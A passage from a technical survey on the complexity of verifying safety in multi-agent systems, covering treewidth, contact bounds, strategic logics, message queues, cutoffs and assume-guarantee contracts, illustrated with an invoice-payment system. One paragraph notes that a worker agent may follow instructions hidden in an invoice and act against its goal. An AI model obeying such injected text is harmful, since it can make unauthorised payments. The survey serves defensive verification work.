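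For general systems, Praveen and Lodaya cite an older theorem by Downey, Fellows and Stege about a pebbling game that can simulate Petri nets. Reachability in that game is fixed-parameter tractable when treewidth and the length of the run are both parameters. This doesn't conflict with Praveen and Lodaya's W[1]-hardness result, in which the width of the net is the only parameter and the runs get longer as the formula grows. Length in the older theorem is the number of individual moves, so a run in which 100 agents each move three times has length 300. If length is measured in rounds in which every agent may move, as in the line example, the same limit allows much more activity.

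### Few contacts per agent

A worker may take thousands of steps to read a long contract without affecting any other agent. A horizon has to include all of those steps. A contact bound limits only how many times an agent interacts with others, so it can take any number of steps between interactions.

Brafman and Domshlak asked in *From One to Many* (2008) how much harder it is to plan for a team than for each member separately. Planning means finding actions that lead to a goal. If the goal is a bad state, a plan is a violating run, so a planning algorithm also checks safety. The planner makes every agent's choices, which suits a formal model that treats a language model's output as a free choice.

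In this model, each fact about the world is either true or false, and each action belongs to one agent. A fact is internal to an agent if no other agent's actions require or change it. An action is internal if it involves only internal facts; otherwise it is public. The paper's example is a fleet of trucks. Driving is internal to a truck, but loading a package at a depot that other trucks also serve is public, since it changes what those trucks can load. Each public action in an agent's plan is a coordination point.

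The algorithm searches over coordination points and fills in the rest later:

1. Set a limit δ on the number of coordination points per agent, starting with 1.
2. List every possible schedule for each agent. A schedule consists of up to δ public actions, each with a time slot between 1 and nδ. The slots only fix the order of public actions, so any number of internal actions can happen between two of them.
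3. Remove the schedules that the agent can't carry out by itself, because no sequence of internal actions gets it from one public action to the next.
4. Look for one schedule per agent such that they all fit together. If an action requires a public fact, some earlier action must have made it true, and no action in between may have undone it.
5. If there is no such combination, increase δ by 1 and start again.

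Finding the combination in the fourth step is the same type of problem as checking a single moment, with schedules in place of local states, so the table method applies. If each agent has a public actions and the constraints have treewidth w, this step takes time on the order of

n · (nδa)^((δ+1)(w+1))

The third step plans for each agent alone, once per schedule. This adds little running time if each agent has few internal facts. The exponent does not depend on the length of the agents' plans.

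The journal paper *On the complexity of planning for agent teams* (2013) gives a running time that is exponential only in the treewidth and the number of interactions of the busiest agent, and polynomial in the team size n. But n is raised to a power that grows with both parameters, so the bound is polynomial when both are fixed but does not establish fixed-parameter tractability.

The degree strongly affects the running time. In a line of 100 agents with four public actions and at most two contacts each, an agent has 319,201 possible schedules. Comparing the schedules of every pair of neighbours takes about 10¹³ checks, or four months at a million checks per second. Allowing a third contact increases the time to more than 250,000 years.

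A safety proof also needs a limit on δ. A planner can keep increasing δ until it finds a plan, but if no plan exists, the loop never ends. The system itself must therefore enforce the contact bound, for example with software that closes a worker's channel after its second message. The algorithm can then stop at δ = 2, and if it has found no plan by then, the bad state is unreachable.

An orchestrator can also raise the treewidth. In the basic version of the algorithm, the rule about required facts links all agents whose actions can affect the same third agent. If 100 workers can all affect the orchestrator, this links every worker to every other, and the treewidth rises from 1 to 100. Brafman and Domshlak avoid this by having each schedule specify which agent will supply each public fact that an action requires, and in which time slot. This creates more schedules to consider, but every rule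 then concerns only two agents, so the treewidth is again that of the graph of direct interactions.

The time slots prevent circular waiting. Suppose three agents form a ring where A contacts B only after hearing from C, B contacts C only after hearing from A, and C contacts A only after hearing from B. Each pair can agree on its own exchange, but no agent can go first. This can't happen on a tree, because a circular wait requires a cycle in the communication graph. On a tree, neighbours only need to agree on the order of their own exchanges, so the algorithm doesn't need time slots.

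### Agents that never return to an earlier state

An agent with d local states that never returns to an earlier state makes at most d − 1 moves, and so has at most d − 1 contacts. Many task lifecycles come close to this pattern. In the model by Allegrini and co-authors, a sub-task goes from created to completed or failed, and the main reason it might go back is a retry. If the system allows at most three retries, the modeller can remove the loop by giving each attempt its own copy of the states. The worker in the invoice system goes back to "idle" after each payment, so it doesn't meet the restriction, but a worker that handles one invoice, asks for approval once and then shuts down would meet it.

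The polynomial-time methods of Kanellakis and Smolka for tree-shaped processes work only in loosely connected networks. In tightly coupled networks, detecting blocking and checking termination are NP-complete even for tree-shaped processes. In loosely connected networks, both problems become NP-complete once different paths through a process can lead to the same state, even if agents never return to an earlier state.

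If every agent also has a fixed maximum size, its number of contacts is bounded too. Agents with at most 11 local states have at most ten contacts each, so Brafman and Domshlak's theorem implies that their algorithm runs in polynomial time at bounded treewidth. (Kanellakis and Smolka do not prove this.) Unless P = NP, the NP-completeness must therefore come from processes that grow with the problem. The polynomial bound is of little practical use, though, because its exponent is 22 even on a tree.

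### A small core with many simple parts

Like treewidth, the vertex cover number measures how simple a graph is. It is the size of the smallest vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every edge. If it is small, the graph consists of a small core and any number of other nodes linked only to the core. Praveen and Lodaya proved that checking a 1-safe Petri net against a formula of monadic second-order logic is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are the vertex cover number of the net's graph and the length of the formula. Their result does not limit the number of steps.

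Their example is a machine that picks up one unit each of three raw materials, processes them and starts again. Each unit in stock is a place with a token. With 40, 35 and 25 units of the three materials, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of remaining units. But units of the same material are interchangeable, so only the amount of each material matters, which leaves 41 × 36 × 26 = 38,376 combinations.

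The algorithm also avoids going through the amounts one by one, by using a whole-number variable for each possible move of the core to count how often the run makes that move. Linear equations require the run to enter each state of the core as often as it leaves it, apart from the first and last states. Inequalities prevent the run from using more of a material than is in stock. Solving such a system is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of variables.

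That number can be very large, since the places outside a core of k places can be linked to it in up to 4^(2^(2k)) ways. For k = 2, this is about 4.3 billion, although a real system would use only a few of them. The formula also has to be short, because a long one can encode the satisfiability problem even with a core of two places.

Few agent systems meet this condition. In the Petri net version of the invoice system, a worker's own moves link its eight places. A vertex cover must therefore include at least one place from every worker, so for 100 workers the vertex cover number is at least 100. The theorem applies to a small orchestrator that processes a pile of 100 invoices by itself, where each invoice is either still in the pile or gone.

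A small vertex cover also helps with general Petri nets, in which a place can hold any number of tokens. *Small Vertex Cover makes Petri Net Coverability and Boundedness Easier* (2010) considers whether a run can put at least a given number of tokens on certain places. Deciding this requires exponential memory in general. If the vertex cover number and the number of tokens a single arc can move are both treated as parameters, polynomial memory is enough, apart from a factor that depends only on those two parameters.

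### One hundred workers

Suppose each of 100 workers receives one job, which can be of two kinds, and answers yes or no. At any point, there are seven possibilities for what a worker and its superior have exchanged: nothing yet, one of two jobs, or one of four combinations of job and answer. The calculations in this table are illustrative and assume that an orchestrator or manager has 20 local states.

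| Arrangement | Contacts of the busiest agent | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator, workers in any order | 200 | up to 6 × 10⁸⁵ |
| One orchestrator, workers in a fixed order | 4 in each stage | 14,000 |
| Hierarchy with up to five subordinates per manager | 12 | 57 million |

With a single orchestrator, the communication graph is a star, and every worker has two contacts but the orchestrator has 200. Brafman and Domshlak's bound depends on the agent with the most contacts, so the exponent is 402. Recording the exchange with each worker separately gives 20 × 7¹⁰⁰ combinations.

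A better algorithm can't always avoid this. Satisfiability remains NP-complete when no variable occurs more than three times. An agent system can encode such a formula with one worker per variable, which privately chooses "true" or "false". For each clause, the orchestrator asks a worker to confirm a value that satisfies it, and a worker with the other value can't respond. The orchestrator reaches its final state only if the formula is satisfiable. The workers have constant size and at most three contacts, and the orchestrator needs about one local state per clause. So limiting the workers' contacts is not enough if the orchestrator's contacts and memory can grow.

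The problem is harder still if the number of contacts is unlimited for every agent. Majster-Cederbaum and Semmelrock prove this for stars as well as lines in *Reachability in Cooperating Systems with Architectural Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (2013). They take an arbitrary system and add a control component at the centre, through which all communication passes. To carry out a joint move, the control component first checks that every participant can take part. If they all can, it has them move one after another. In total, it needs about two local states for each participant in each joint move. This number is modest but grows with the system, so Malkis's polynomial bound for threads around a shared memory doesn't apply.

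A fixed order makes the star much easier to verify. Suppose the orchestrator gives worker 1 its job, waits for the answer, updates its notes and moves on to worker 2, never returning to an earlier worker. We can redraw this orchestrator as a chain of 100 stages. Each stage receives the notes from the previous stage, handles one worker and passes the notes on, so it has at most four contacts. With 20 possible contents for the notes and seven possible exchanges, each stage has 140 combinations.

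The orchestrator's notes have to stay small. They have 101 possible values if it only counts the yes answers, but 2¹⁰⁰ if it records which worker gave which answer. The orchestrator in the invoice system also breaks the fixed order, because it has to contact a worker again whenever a supplier amends an invoice.

A hierarchy doesn't need a fixed order. With five workers per team, 100 workers need 20 team leads, four managers above them and one at the top, for a total of 125 agents. Each team lead has 12 contacts, two with each worker and two with its own manager. Adding workers adds levels, but no agent has to have more contacts.

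Since the graph is a tree, the check can start with the workers and move upwards. For each team, it determines which of the seven exchanges with the next level are possible, and whether a bad state can occur in the team during each one. For a team lead, it searches at most 20 × 7⁶, or about 2.4 million, combinations of the lead's local state and its exchanges so far with its manager and five workers. The 24 leads and middle managers account for nearly all of the 57 million combinations for the whole tree, which a computer can check in about a minute. If each agent has 20 local states, there are more than 10¹⁶² combinations of all the agents' local states.

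The same check takes five days if every agent below the top has a second job, and 64 years if each has a third. If the managers forward each worker's answer separately instead of combining the answers into one report, the agent at the top has at least 100 contacts, and the contact bound fails there as it does for a single orchestrator.

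## Strategic agents, message queues and an unlimited number of agents

In the basic model, every agent chooses freely, every message arrives immediately and the number of agents is fixed. Dropping any one of these assumptions changes the complexity of verification. Some of the resulting problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has.

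| Change to the basic model | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Can any run reach a bad state? | PSPACE-complete |
| A team tries to keep the system safe, and its members see everything | Can the team succeed whatever the other agents do? | EXPTIME-complete |
| The team's goal can be any formula of a richer logic | Can the team force it? | 2EXPTIME-complete, if the input lists every global state |
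| Team members see only part of the system and remember everything they have seen | Can the team keep the system safe? | undecidable |
| Every agent pursues its own goal | Does some equilibrium have a given property? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Messages wait in queues of unlimited length | Can any run reach a bad state? | undecidable in general, PSPACE-complete if the network has no cycles |
| The number of agents is unlimited | Is the system safe for every number of agents? | undecidable in general, EXPSPACE-complete for one orchestrator with identical workers |

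### What a team can force

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a team of agents can achieve against all the others. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□safe holds if the agents in team A have a joint strategy that keeps the system safe forever, whatever the other agents do. Safety in the basic model is the case with an empty team, so the property has to hold for every choice by every agent.

*Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* (Bulling, Dix and Jamroga) uses the example of two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with positions 0, 1 and 2. In each step, each robot either pushes or waits. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, the carriage moves the other way, and if both robots do the same thing, it stays put. Robot 1 can't force the carriage from position 0 to position 1, because robot 2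 might make the same choice as robot 1 every time. But robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2.

An algorithm finds such strategies by elimination:

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. Remove every state in which the team has no joint action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the others do.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

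The team can stay safe forever from exactly the states that remain. In the example, robot 1 has a suitable action at both states 0 and 2, so the algorithm removes neither and stops immediately.

The running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the number of transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents because each transition combines one action per agent. With 20 agents and three actions each, every state has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, outgoing transitions. In *Do Agents Make Model Checking Explode (Computationally)?*, Jamroga and Dix measured the input by its states and agents instead. They first classified the problem as complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, the outcome is good?". They later warned that this holds only for formulas in which "not" applies to basic facts alone. In the corrected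 version, *Model Checking Abilities of Agents*, the problem is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for Σ₂ᴾ. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) give the same classification in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*.

That measure still counts global states. If the input lists only the agents' local states, as in the basic model, the complexity rises again. The following table combines completeness results from Bulling and colleagues.

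| Question | Input lists all transitions | Input lists global states and agents | Input lists local states and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can happen in some run, or must happen in all? | P | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
| What can a team force if its members see everything? | P | Δ₃ᴾ | EXPTIME |
| What can a team force if its members see only part of the state and have no memory? | Δ₂ᴾ | Δ₃ᴾ | PSPACE |

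A violating run is a single path, but a strategy branches like a tree because it must cover every possible move by the other agents. The known algorithms for deciding what a team that sees everything can force take exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, even if P equals PSPACE, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ.

In the last row of the table, hiding information makes the problem harder when the input lists all transitions but easier when it lists only local states. An agent that sees only its own local state, and remembers nothing else, needs a strategy with one entry per local state. Ten agents with 20 local states each therefore need 200 entries. An algorithm can try every way of filling in these entries and check safety as in the basic model, reusing the same memory each time. If each agent sees the whole system, its strategy needs an entry for each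 of the roughly 10¹³ global states.

The model can also be smaller when many agents share a role. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) assigns each agent a role that determines its available actions. If only how many agents in a role choose each action matters, 20 workers in the same role with three actions each have 231 possible joint choices instead of 3.5 billion.

A richer logic, ATL*, can freely combine conditions on time. For example, it can express that a team can ensure payments keep going out as long as invoices keep arriving. Checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, even if the input lists every transition, so it can take time 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial. The double exponential comes from the length of the formula. If strategies may depend only on the current state, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

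### When agents remember but can't see everything

Suppose robot 1 in the carriage example can't tell positions 0 and 2 apart. It can no longer wait at one and push at the other, because it has to do the same thing in both. Memory can partly make up for this kind of limit. Bulling and colleagues describe a version in which robot 2 can't tell positions 0 and 1 apart. If one robot pushes and the other waits for three steps, both can work out the carriage's position from what they have seen. They can then move it to any position and hold it there, which they can't do without memory.

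The general problem is undecidable when agents have partial views and unlimited memory. The founders of ATL announced this result based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof that needs only three agents. Agents 1 and 2 work as a team to avoid an error state forever, and agent 3 works against them.

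The proof turns a Turing machine into such a game. Agent 3's choices determine which square of the tape, or which gap between two squares, a run represents, and neither team member can fully observe those choices. At the square with the head, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by announcing the machine's next move, such as "move right into control state r". Agent 1 can't distinguish this run from the run for the gap on the right, so it must announce the same move there. Agent 2 has to repeat the announcement in the gap. Agent 2 can't distinguish the gap from the next square, so it also announces the move at that square, which receives the head. Moves to the left work the same way with agents 1 and 2 swapped. Agent 3 can always create more squares, so the tape has no limit. The team can avoid the error state forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for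 every machine whether it halts.

This result concerns the search for a strategy. If the agents' programs are already fixed and finite, checking them is still in PSPACE. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) gives several conditions under which the search becomes decidable again. Limiting each agent's memory is enough, since the contents of a limited memory can be part of the agent's local state. It is also enough for all the members of a team to have the same information, for instance because they share everything they observe, as they can in a group chat, which is the worst arrangement for treewidth.

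Berthon and colleagues also prove decidability when the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as those below it. The order may change during a run. Two workers on the same team who each see only their own invoice don't meet this condition, because neither sees the other's invoice.

### Agents with their own goals

In the invoice system, the approver can prevent every bad payment by refusing all requests, but then nobody gets paid. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. If every other driver might be trying to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage. Rational verification avoids such conclusions by assuming that the other agents pursue their own goals.

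The usual assumption is that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies whether some equilibrium produces a run with a given property. This question also covers safety, since every equilibrium is safe if none produces a run that reaches a bad state. If the agents' goals and the property are formulas of linear temporal logic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, whether the input lists the global states or describes the system more compactly.

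Simpler goals make it easier. A GR(1) formula has the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then so do those". When all the goals are of this type, Gutierrez and colleagues look for an equilibrium as follows:

1. Choose which agents will achieve their goals.
2. For each of the remaining agents, find the states from which the others can jointly stop it from achieving its goal.
3. Delete every joint move from which such an agent could escape to a state where the others can't stop it.
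4. In what is left, look for an endless run that has the desired property and achieves the goals of the agents chosen in step 1.

The agents that miss their goals then have no reason to deviate, because the others would block them if they did. Ten agents give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets to try in the first step. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the property can be any formula of linear temporal logic, but takes polynomial time for a fixed number of agents if the property is also a GR(1) formula. The payment rule can be written as a GR(1) formula even though it forbids something outright. A worker never leaves the state "paid, outdated", so a run violates the rule exactly when some worker is in that state infinitely often.

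Gutierrez and colleagues describe the second case as fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents. But their construction multiplies the number of states by |γ|ᴺ, where |γ| is the size of a goal and N is the number of agents. The exponent on the input size therefore grows with N unless the goals have bounded size. The input also lists all the global states, so the result doesn't conflict with the earlier evidence that checking k agents from their local states isn't fixed-parameter tractable.

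If the agents' strategies are already given, the task is to check whether they form an equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* shows that checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, even over a limited number of steps, when each agent's goal is to reach certain states. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter, because every agent's strategy must remain a best response after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Checking for one is nevertheless in PSPACE, because the algorithm can split the work into parts that run in parallel, while the check for a Nash equilibrium has steps that must follow one another.

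The equilibrium assumption is a serious weakness for a payment system. A worker that follows instructions hidden in an invoice may act against its assigned goal. A proof that considers every action the worker is permitted to take still applies in that case, but a proof about equilibria does not.

### Queues without a limit

With handshakes, a sender has to wait until the receiver is ready. Real agents often put a message in the receiver's inbox and carry on. If inboxes have no size limit, the system has infinitely many global states, even though each agent has only a few local states.

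Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo showed in 1983 that two finite-state machines with a queue in each direction can simulate a Turing machine. One way to do it is to keep the tape in the queues:

1. Machine A sends the contents of the tape to machine B, one symbol at a time, with a mark at the head's position and another at the end.
2. Machine B sends each symbol straight back.
3. As the symbols return, A sends out an updated copy of the tape. It changes only the symbols at and next to the head, so it never has to remember more than a few at a time.

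Each round carries out one step of the Turing machine, and a longer tape makes the queues longer. Suppose the bad state is the one in which A sees the head in the control state "accept". Deciding whether this state is reachable then means deciding whether the Turing machine ever accepts, which is impossible in general.

*Context-Bounded Analysis of Concurrent Queue Systems* (La Torre, Madhusudan and Parlato, 2008) shows which networks avoid this problem. It represents the network as a graph with a node for each agent and an undirected edge for each queue. For finite-state agents that share no memory, reachability is decidable exactly when this graph has no cycles, and it is then PSPACE-complete. Two queues between the same two agents count as a cycle.

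| Network with unlimited queues | Treewidth | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline in which messages only go forwards | 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| Orchestrator whose workers never reply | 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| Workers who all report to one collector | 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| Orchestrator and one worker who replies | 1 | undecidable |
| Orchestrator with two workers who report to a separate collector | 2 | undecidable |

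So small treewidth doesn't help here, because any exchange of requests and replies makes the problem undecidable. In the last network, no agent replies to another, but the four agents still form a cycle if we ignore the direction of the messages.

To prove decidability for networks without cycles, La Torre and colleagues point all the queues away from one agent, the root of a tree. To reverse a queue, they let the original receiver send the messages it would have received, while the original sender accepts only messages it would have sent. This gives the same answer as long as all the queues are empty at the end, and a small change to the agents ensures this. Once every message travels away from the root, no agent can influence an agent above it. Each sender can therefore wait until the receiver is ready for a message without changing which states are reachable. The queues then act like handshakes,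 and the system is finite again.

Shared memory removes this advantage. If two agents have a common memory, a single queue from one to the other makes reachability undecidable. The condition is also stricter for agents that can call themselves on subtasks, and so need a stack to track unfinished calls. If they read new messages only when the stack is empty, reachability is decidable exactly when the network has no cycles and no agent has more than one incoming queue. A collector that receives reports from two such workers violates this condition.

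An operator can avoid undecidability by limiting the length of the queues. A queue with room for ten messages of five kinds can be modelled as a line of ten small agents, each holding one message or nothing. The problem is then PSPACE-complete again, but the queue alone has up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of local states. Reachability is also decidable if messages can get lost at any time, or if the receiver can take them in any order and the number of kinds is limited.

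La Torre and colleagues propose limiting the run instead. They divide it into contexts. In each context, only one agent is active and it reads from only one queue, but it may take any number of steps and write to all its outgoing queues. Checking all runs with at most k context changes takes time exponential in the size of the program and doubly exponential in k. The method also works for finite-state agents with shared memory, but it does not cover runs with more than k changes.

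### The treewidth of a run

Treewidth becomes useful for systems with message queues if we measure the treewidth of the run instead of the network. A run can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are events, such as sending or receiving a message. Edges connect each agent's consecutive events and connect the sending of each message to its receipt.

If one agent sends a million messages and another then reads them all, the graph is a ladder, with the sender's events on one side, the receiver's on the other and a rung for each message. Its treewidth is 2, even though a million messages were waiting in the queue at one point. In contrast, the two machines that simulate a Turing machine produce a graph that contains a grid, because each round adds a row of events, with about one event per square of the tape, and messages link each row to the next. The treewidth of this graph grows with both the length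 of the tape and the number of rounds.

P. Madhusudan and Gennaro Parlato showed in 2011 that bounded treewidth of these graphs explains why many restrictions on queues and stacks make verification decidable. These restrictions include networks without cycles, limited queue lengths and a limited number of context changes (Aiswarya, 2019, *Using Tree-width for the verification of infinite state systems*). For runs whose graphs have treewidth at most k, reachability is EXPTIME-complete. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the tree decompositions of valid runs that reach a bad state, then checks whether it accepts anything. Raising k covers more runs, but no single value covers them all if the system can simulate a Turing machine. Like a check up to a horizon, this method proves safety only if every run stays within the limit.

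In *Verifying Programs by Bounded Tree-Width Behavior Graphs*, Inverso, La Torre and colleagues (2023) describe how to apply this idea with existing tools. They translate a program into one that guesses a tree decomposition of a run, bag by bag. For each bag, the new program checks that the moves between its events are permitted, then keeps only the events shared with the next bag. An ordinary program analyser can search the new program for errors. For sequential programs with recursive calls, the graph of every run has treewidth at most 2, so a small limit covers all runs. Inverso and colleagues also sketch an extension to concurrent programs with shared memory, and expect the approach to handle distributed programs too.

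### Safety for every number of agents

A company that starts new workers whenever it needs them would like a proof that covers any number of workers. Parameterised verification means checking whether a system is safe for every number of workers n. Checking each value in turn, starting from n = 1, finds an error if there is one, but never finishes if the system is safe.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that safety for every number of agents is undecidable in general. The line of agents that simulates a Turing machine shows why. The machine starts on an empty tape, and each agent represents one square. If the machine eventually accepts, it uses only finitely many squares, so a long enough line reaches the bad state. If it never accepts, lines of every length are safe. An algorithm that decided safety for every length would therefore decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever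 accepts, which is impossible.

It is decidable whether an orchestrator with any number of identical workers can reach a bad state. A checker only has to count how many workers are in each local state, and the orchestrator can react to the presence of a worker in some state but can't test whether a count is zero. Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre (2026), in *On Parameterized Verification over Tree Topologies*, show that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Adding one more level, so that each worker can have any number of subordinates, raises the complexity to at least that of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. If the number of levels is unlimited, the problem is undecidable.

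Delpy and colleagues get much better results by limiting the number of phases. In each phase, an agent communicates only with its superior or only with its subordinates, but it can do so any number of times. In their example, a program collects web addresses. Each process receives an address from its parent, starts child processes for the links it finds, gathers their results and passes a list back up, which takes three phases. For any fixed number of phases of at least two, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, however deep the tree is. If the number of phases is part of the input, the problem is complete for 2EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with doubly exponential memory. A manager that takes on a single job, delegates it and reports back also needs only three phases, however many subordinates are involved.

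### Cutoffs

For some systems, checking a small number of agents is enough. These systems have a cutoff, which is a number of agents such that if the system is correct with that many, it is correct with any larger number.

E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs for token rings in 1995. The agents in a token ring pass a single token around in one direction, and only the agent with the token may make certain moves, such as sending a payment. The token carries no information, and the agents don't communicate in any other way. Suppose we want to verify that no two agents are ever paying at the same time. The other agents affect any given pair only by changing how long the token takes to arrive. One agent between the pair on each side of the ring can cause any such delay, so a ring of four behaves like any larger ring, provided that the property doesn't count steps and every agent eventually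 passes the token on. If each agent has eight local states, the ring of four has at most 8⁴ × 4 = 16,384 global states. A ring of two is enough for a property that concerns one agent at a time.

This argument fails if the token can carry a message, because the ring can then act as the tape of a Turing machine. Language-model agents usually pass on text, so the result applies to them only when the order of turns is all that matters.

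Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio extended cutoffs to multi-agent systems in which any number of agents can play each of a few roles. The properties being verified can include what the agents know. To find a cutoff, their method compares the descriptions of a role and the environment to see whether one can imitate the other. If this check succeeds, the cutoff is correct, but the check can fail even when a cutoff exists. For one of the three classes of systems they study, the method always finds a cutoff. The system at the cutoff must still be verified, and state explosion can make that too slow.

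A graph grammar, a set of rules for building a network step by step, can describe more complicated networks. A rule might replace the link between two agents with a new agent linked to both, and applying it repeatedly turns a ring of three agents into a ring of any larger size. Marius Bozga, Radu Iosif, Arnaud Sangnier and Neven Villani (2025) study grammars in which each rule replaces one link, which may join more than two agents, with a small network. All the networks from one such grammar have treewidth below a fixed limit, but verification is still undecidable because a grammar can generate lines of every length.

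Their method turns the grammar into a finite set of Petri nets that count how many agents are in each local state and ignore some information about which agents are linked. The nets allow every run of the real networks and possibly others. If no net can reach a bad state, the system is safe at every size, but a violation in a net may be a false alarm. For a restricted class of systems, they also give an exact algorithm that runs in doubly exponential time.

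## Verifying agents separately and combining the results

The check on the hierarchy of 100 workers reduced each team to a list of possible exchanges with the level above. It used only these lists to check the next level, so it never built a global state. Engineers can also write such summaries themselves and have a model checker confirm them one agent at a time. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, the main way to verify a system without exploring its global states. It depends on finding good summaries, and shortcuts that skip them, such as testing every pair of agents, can miss violations.

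### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract for an agent consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that the agent gives in return. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that agent M guarantees G under assumption A. The simplest rule for combining two agents is:

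1. M₁ guarantees A, whatever its surroundings do.
2. M₂ guarantees G if its surroundings satisfy A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee G.

In the invoice system, let M₁ be the orchestrator, M₂ a worker, and G the rule that the worker never reaches "paid, outdated". A worker becomes outdated only if a correction arrives after it has asked for approval, so let A be "no correction reaches a worker between its request for approval and the end of its job". Under this assumption the worker can only be idle, reading, waiting, cleared or paid, so the second step has to check only five local states. A doesn't need to restrict the approver's decisions, because neither approval nor rejection can make the worker outdated.

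The first step fails for the original orchestrator, which can pass on a correction at any time. This is the same fault that allowed the six-move violation. Suppose the company changes the orchestrator so that it sends an amended invoice as a new job. Workers accept new jobs only when they are idle, so A now holds. (The company may pay the old amount first and settle the difference with the second job, but every payment has approval.)

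With ten workers, the orchestrator has 11 local states. The workers are identical, so checking one is enough. Checking the orchestrator and one worker separately covers 16 local states, while the whole system has up to 130 billion global states.

A contract protects the company only if something else ensures that its assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. Its contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the service reports a limit that is too high, the agent can refund too much without breaking its contract.

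### Circular assumptions

Agents often depend on each other in both directions. Suppose two workers exchange notes about suppliers, and each worker's contract requires it to write down only approved bank accounts as long as the notes it receives contain only approved accounts. Relying on both contracts at once can be sound, although it looks circular. If an unapproved account ever appeared, some worker would have been the first to write one. That worker had received only approved accounts until then, so it would have broken its contract.

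The argument works only if each promise about the next step depends on what has happened so far. Suppose each worker instead promises never to write an unapproved account if the other never does. If both write one in their first step, both assumptions are false, so neither has broken its contract. Circular promises can also fail for liveness properties. If each worker promises to write eventually once the other has written, both can keep their promises without ever writing.

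Adalat and colleagues study agents that act at the same time. In their smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. The agents could be two workers sharing an account that covers one payment, where choosing 1 means making a payment. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither can choose 1. A contract in which the second agent always chooses 0 lets the first choose 1.

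Their method lets every agent rely on all the others' promises, which is sound because the method certifies all the promises together. It turns each promise into a small automaton that detects when the promise has been permanently broken. It then combines these automata with a model of the environment and finds permissions for each agent that ensure every promise is kept. At run time, each agent needs only its own permissions. Certification still works on a product of automata, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues avoids circular reliance by ordering the agents so that each relies only on the promises of agents before it.

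### Finding the contracts

A contract must be strong enough to protect the agent that relies on it, but weak enough that the other agent can keep it. In the invoice system, "the orchestrator sends at most one correction per job" is too weak, because one correction is enough to cause a violation. "The orchestrator never sends anything" would protect the worker, but no useful orchestrator could keep it.

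If a system is safe, a complete description of what the rest of the system can do is always a suitable assumption. But that description can be as large as the global state space it was supposed to replace.

Short contracts probably don't exist for every safe system. If they did, and a program could check them agent by agent in polynomial time, they would be short proofs of safety, which would put the problem in NP. Since checking safety is PSPACE-complete, NP would then equal PSPACE. For the line of agents that simulates a Turing machine, a contract between the two halves may have to summarise an exponentially long computation. The restrictions on treewidth and contacts avoid this by keeping the list of possible exchanges short.

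*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents BMC-Agent, which uses language-model agents to propose contracts for the functions of an ordinary program. A bounded model checker then tests the proposals, and if it finds an unrealistic counterexample, the agents refine the contracts. A bad proposal can waste time, but the model checker determines what counts as verified. BMC-Agent found bugs in real drivers that a model checker could not find when run on the whole program at once.

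Agents based on language models can send each other any text, unlike functions in a program, which have fixed inputs and outputs. Dantas and colleagues found no general framework for combining proofs about such agents in arbitrary arrangements.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Testing each agent alone, without contracts, isn't enough to show that the team is safe, as Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. In his model, each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules define which capabilities together produce another. An agent's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach, found by starting with its own and applying the rules until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

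The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together → f

Only f is forbidden. Neither an agent with only u₁ nor an agent with only u₂ can reach f alone, but the two together can. For instance, if one agent can add suppliers to the company's register and another can pay registered suppliers, together they can pay a supplier that doesn't exist.

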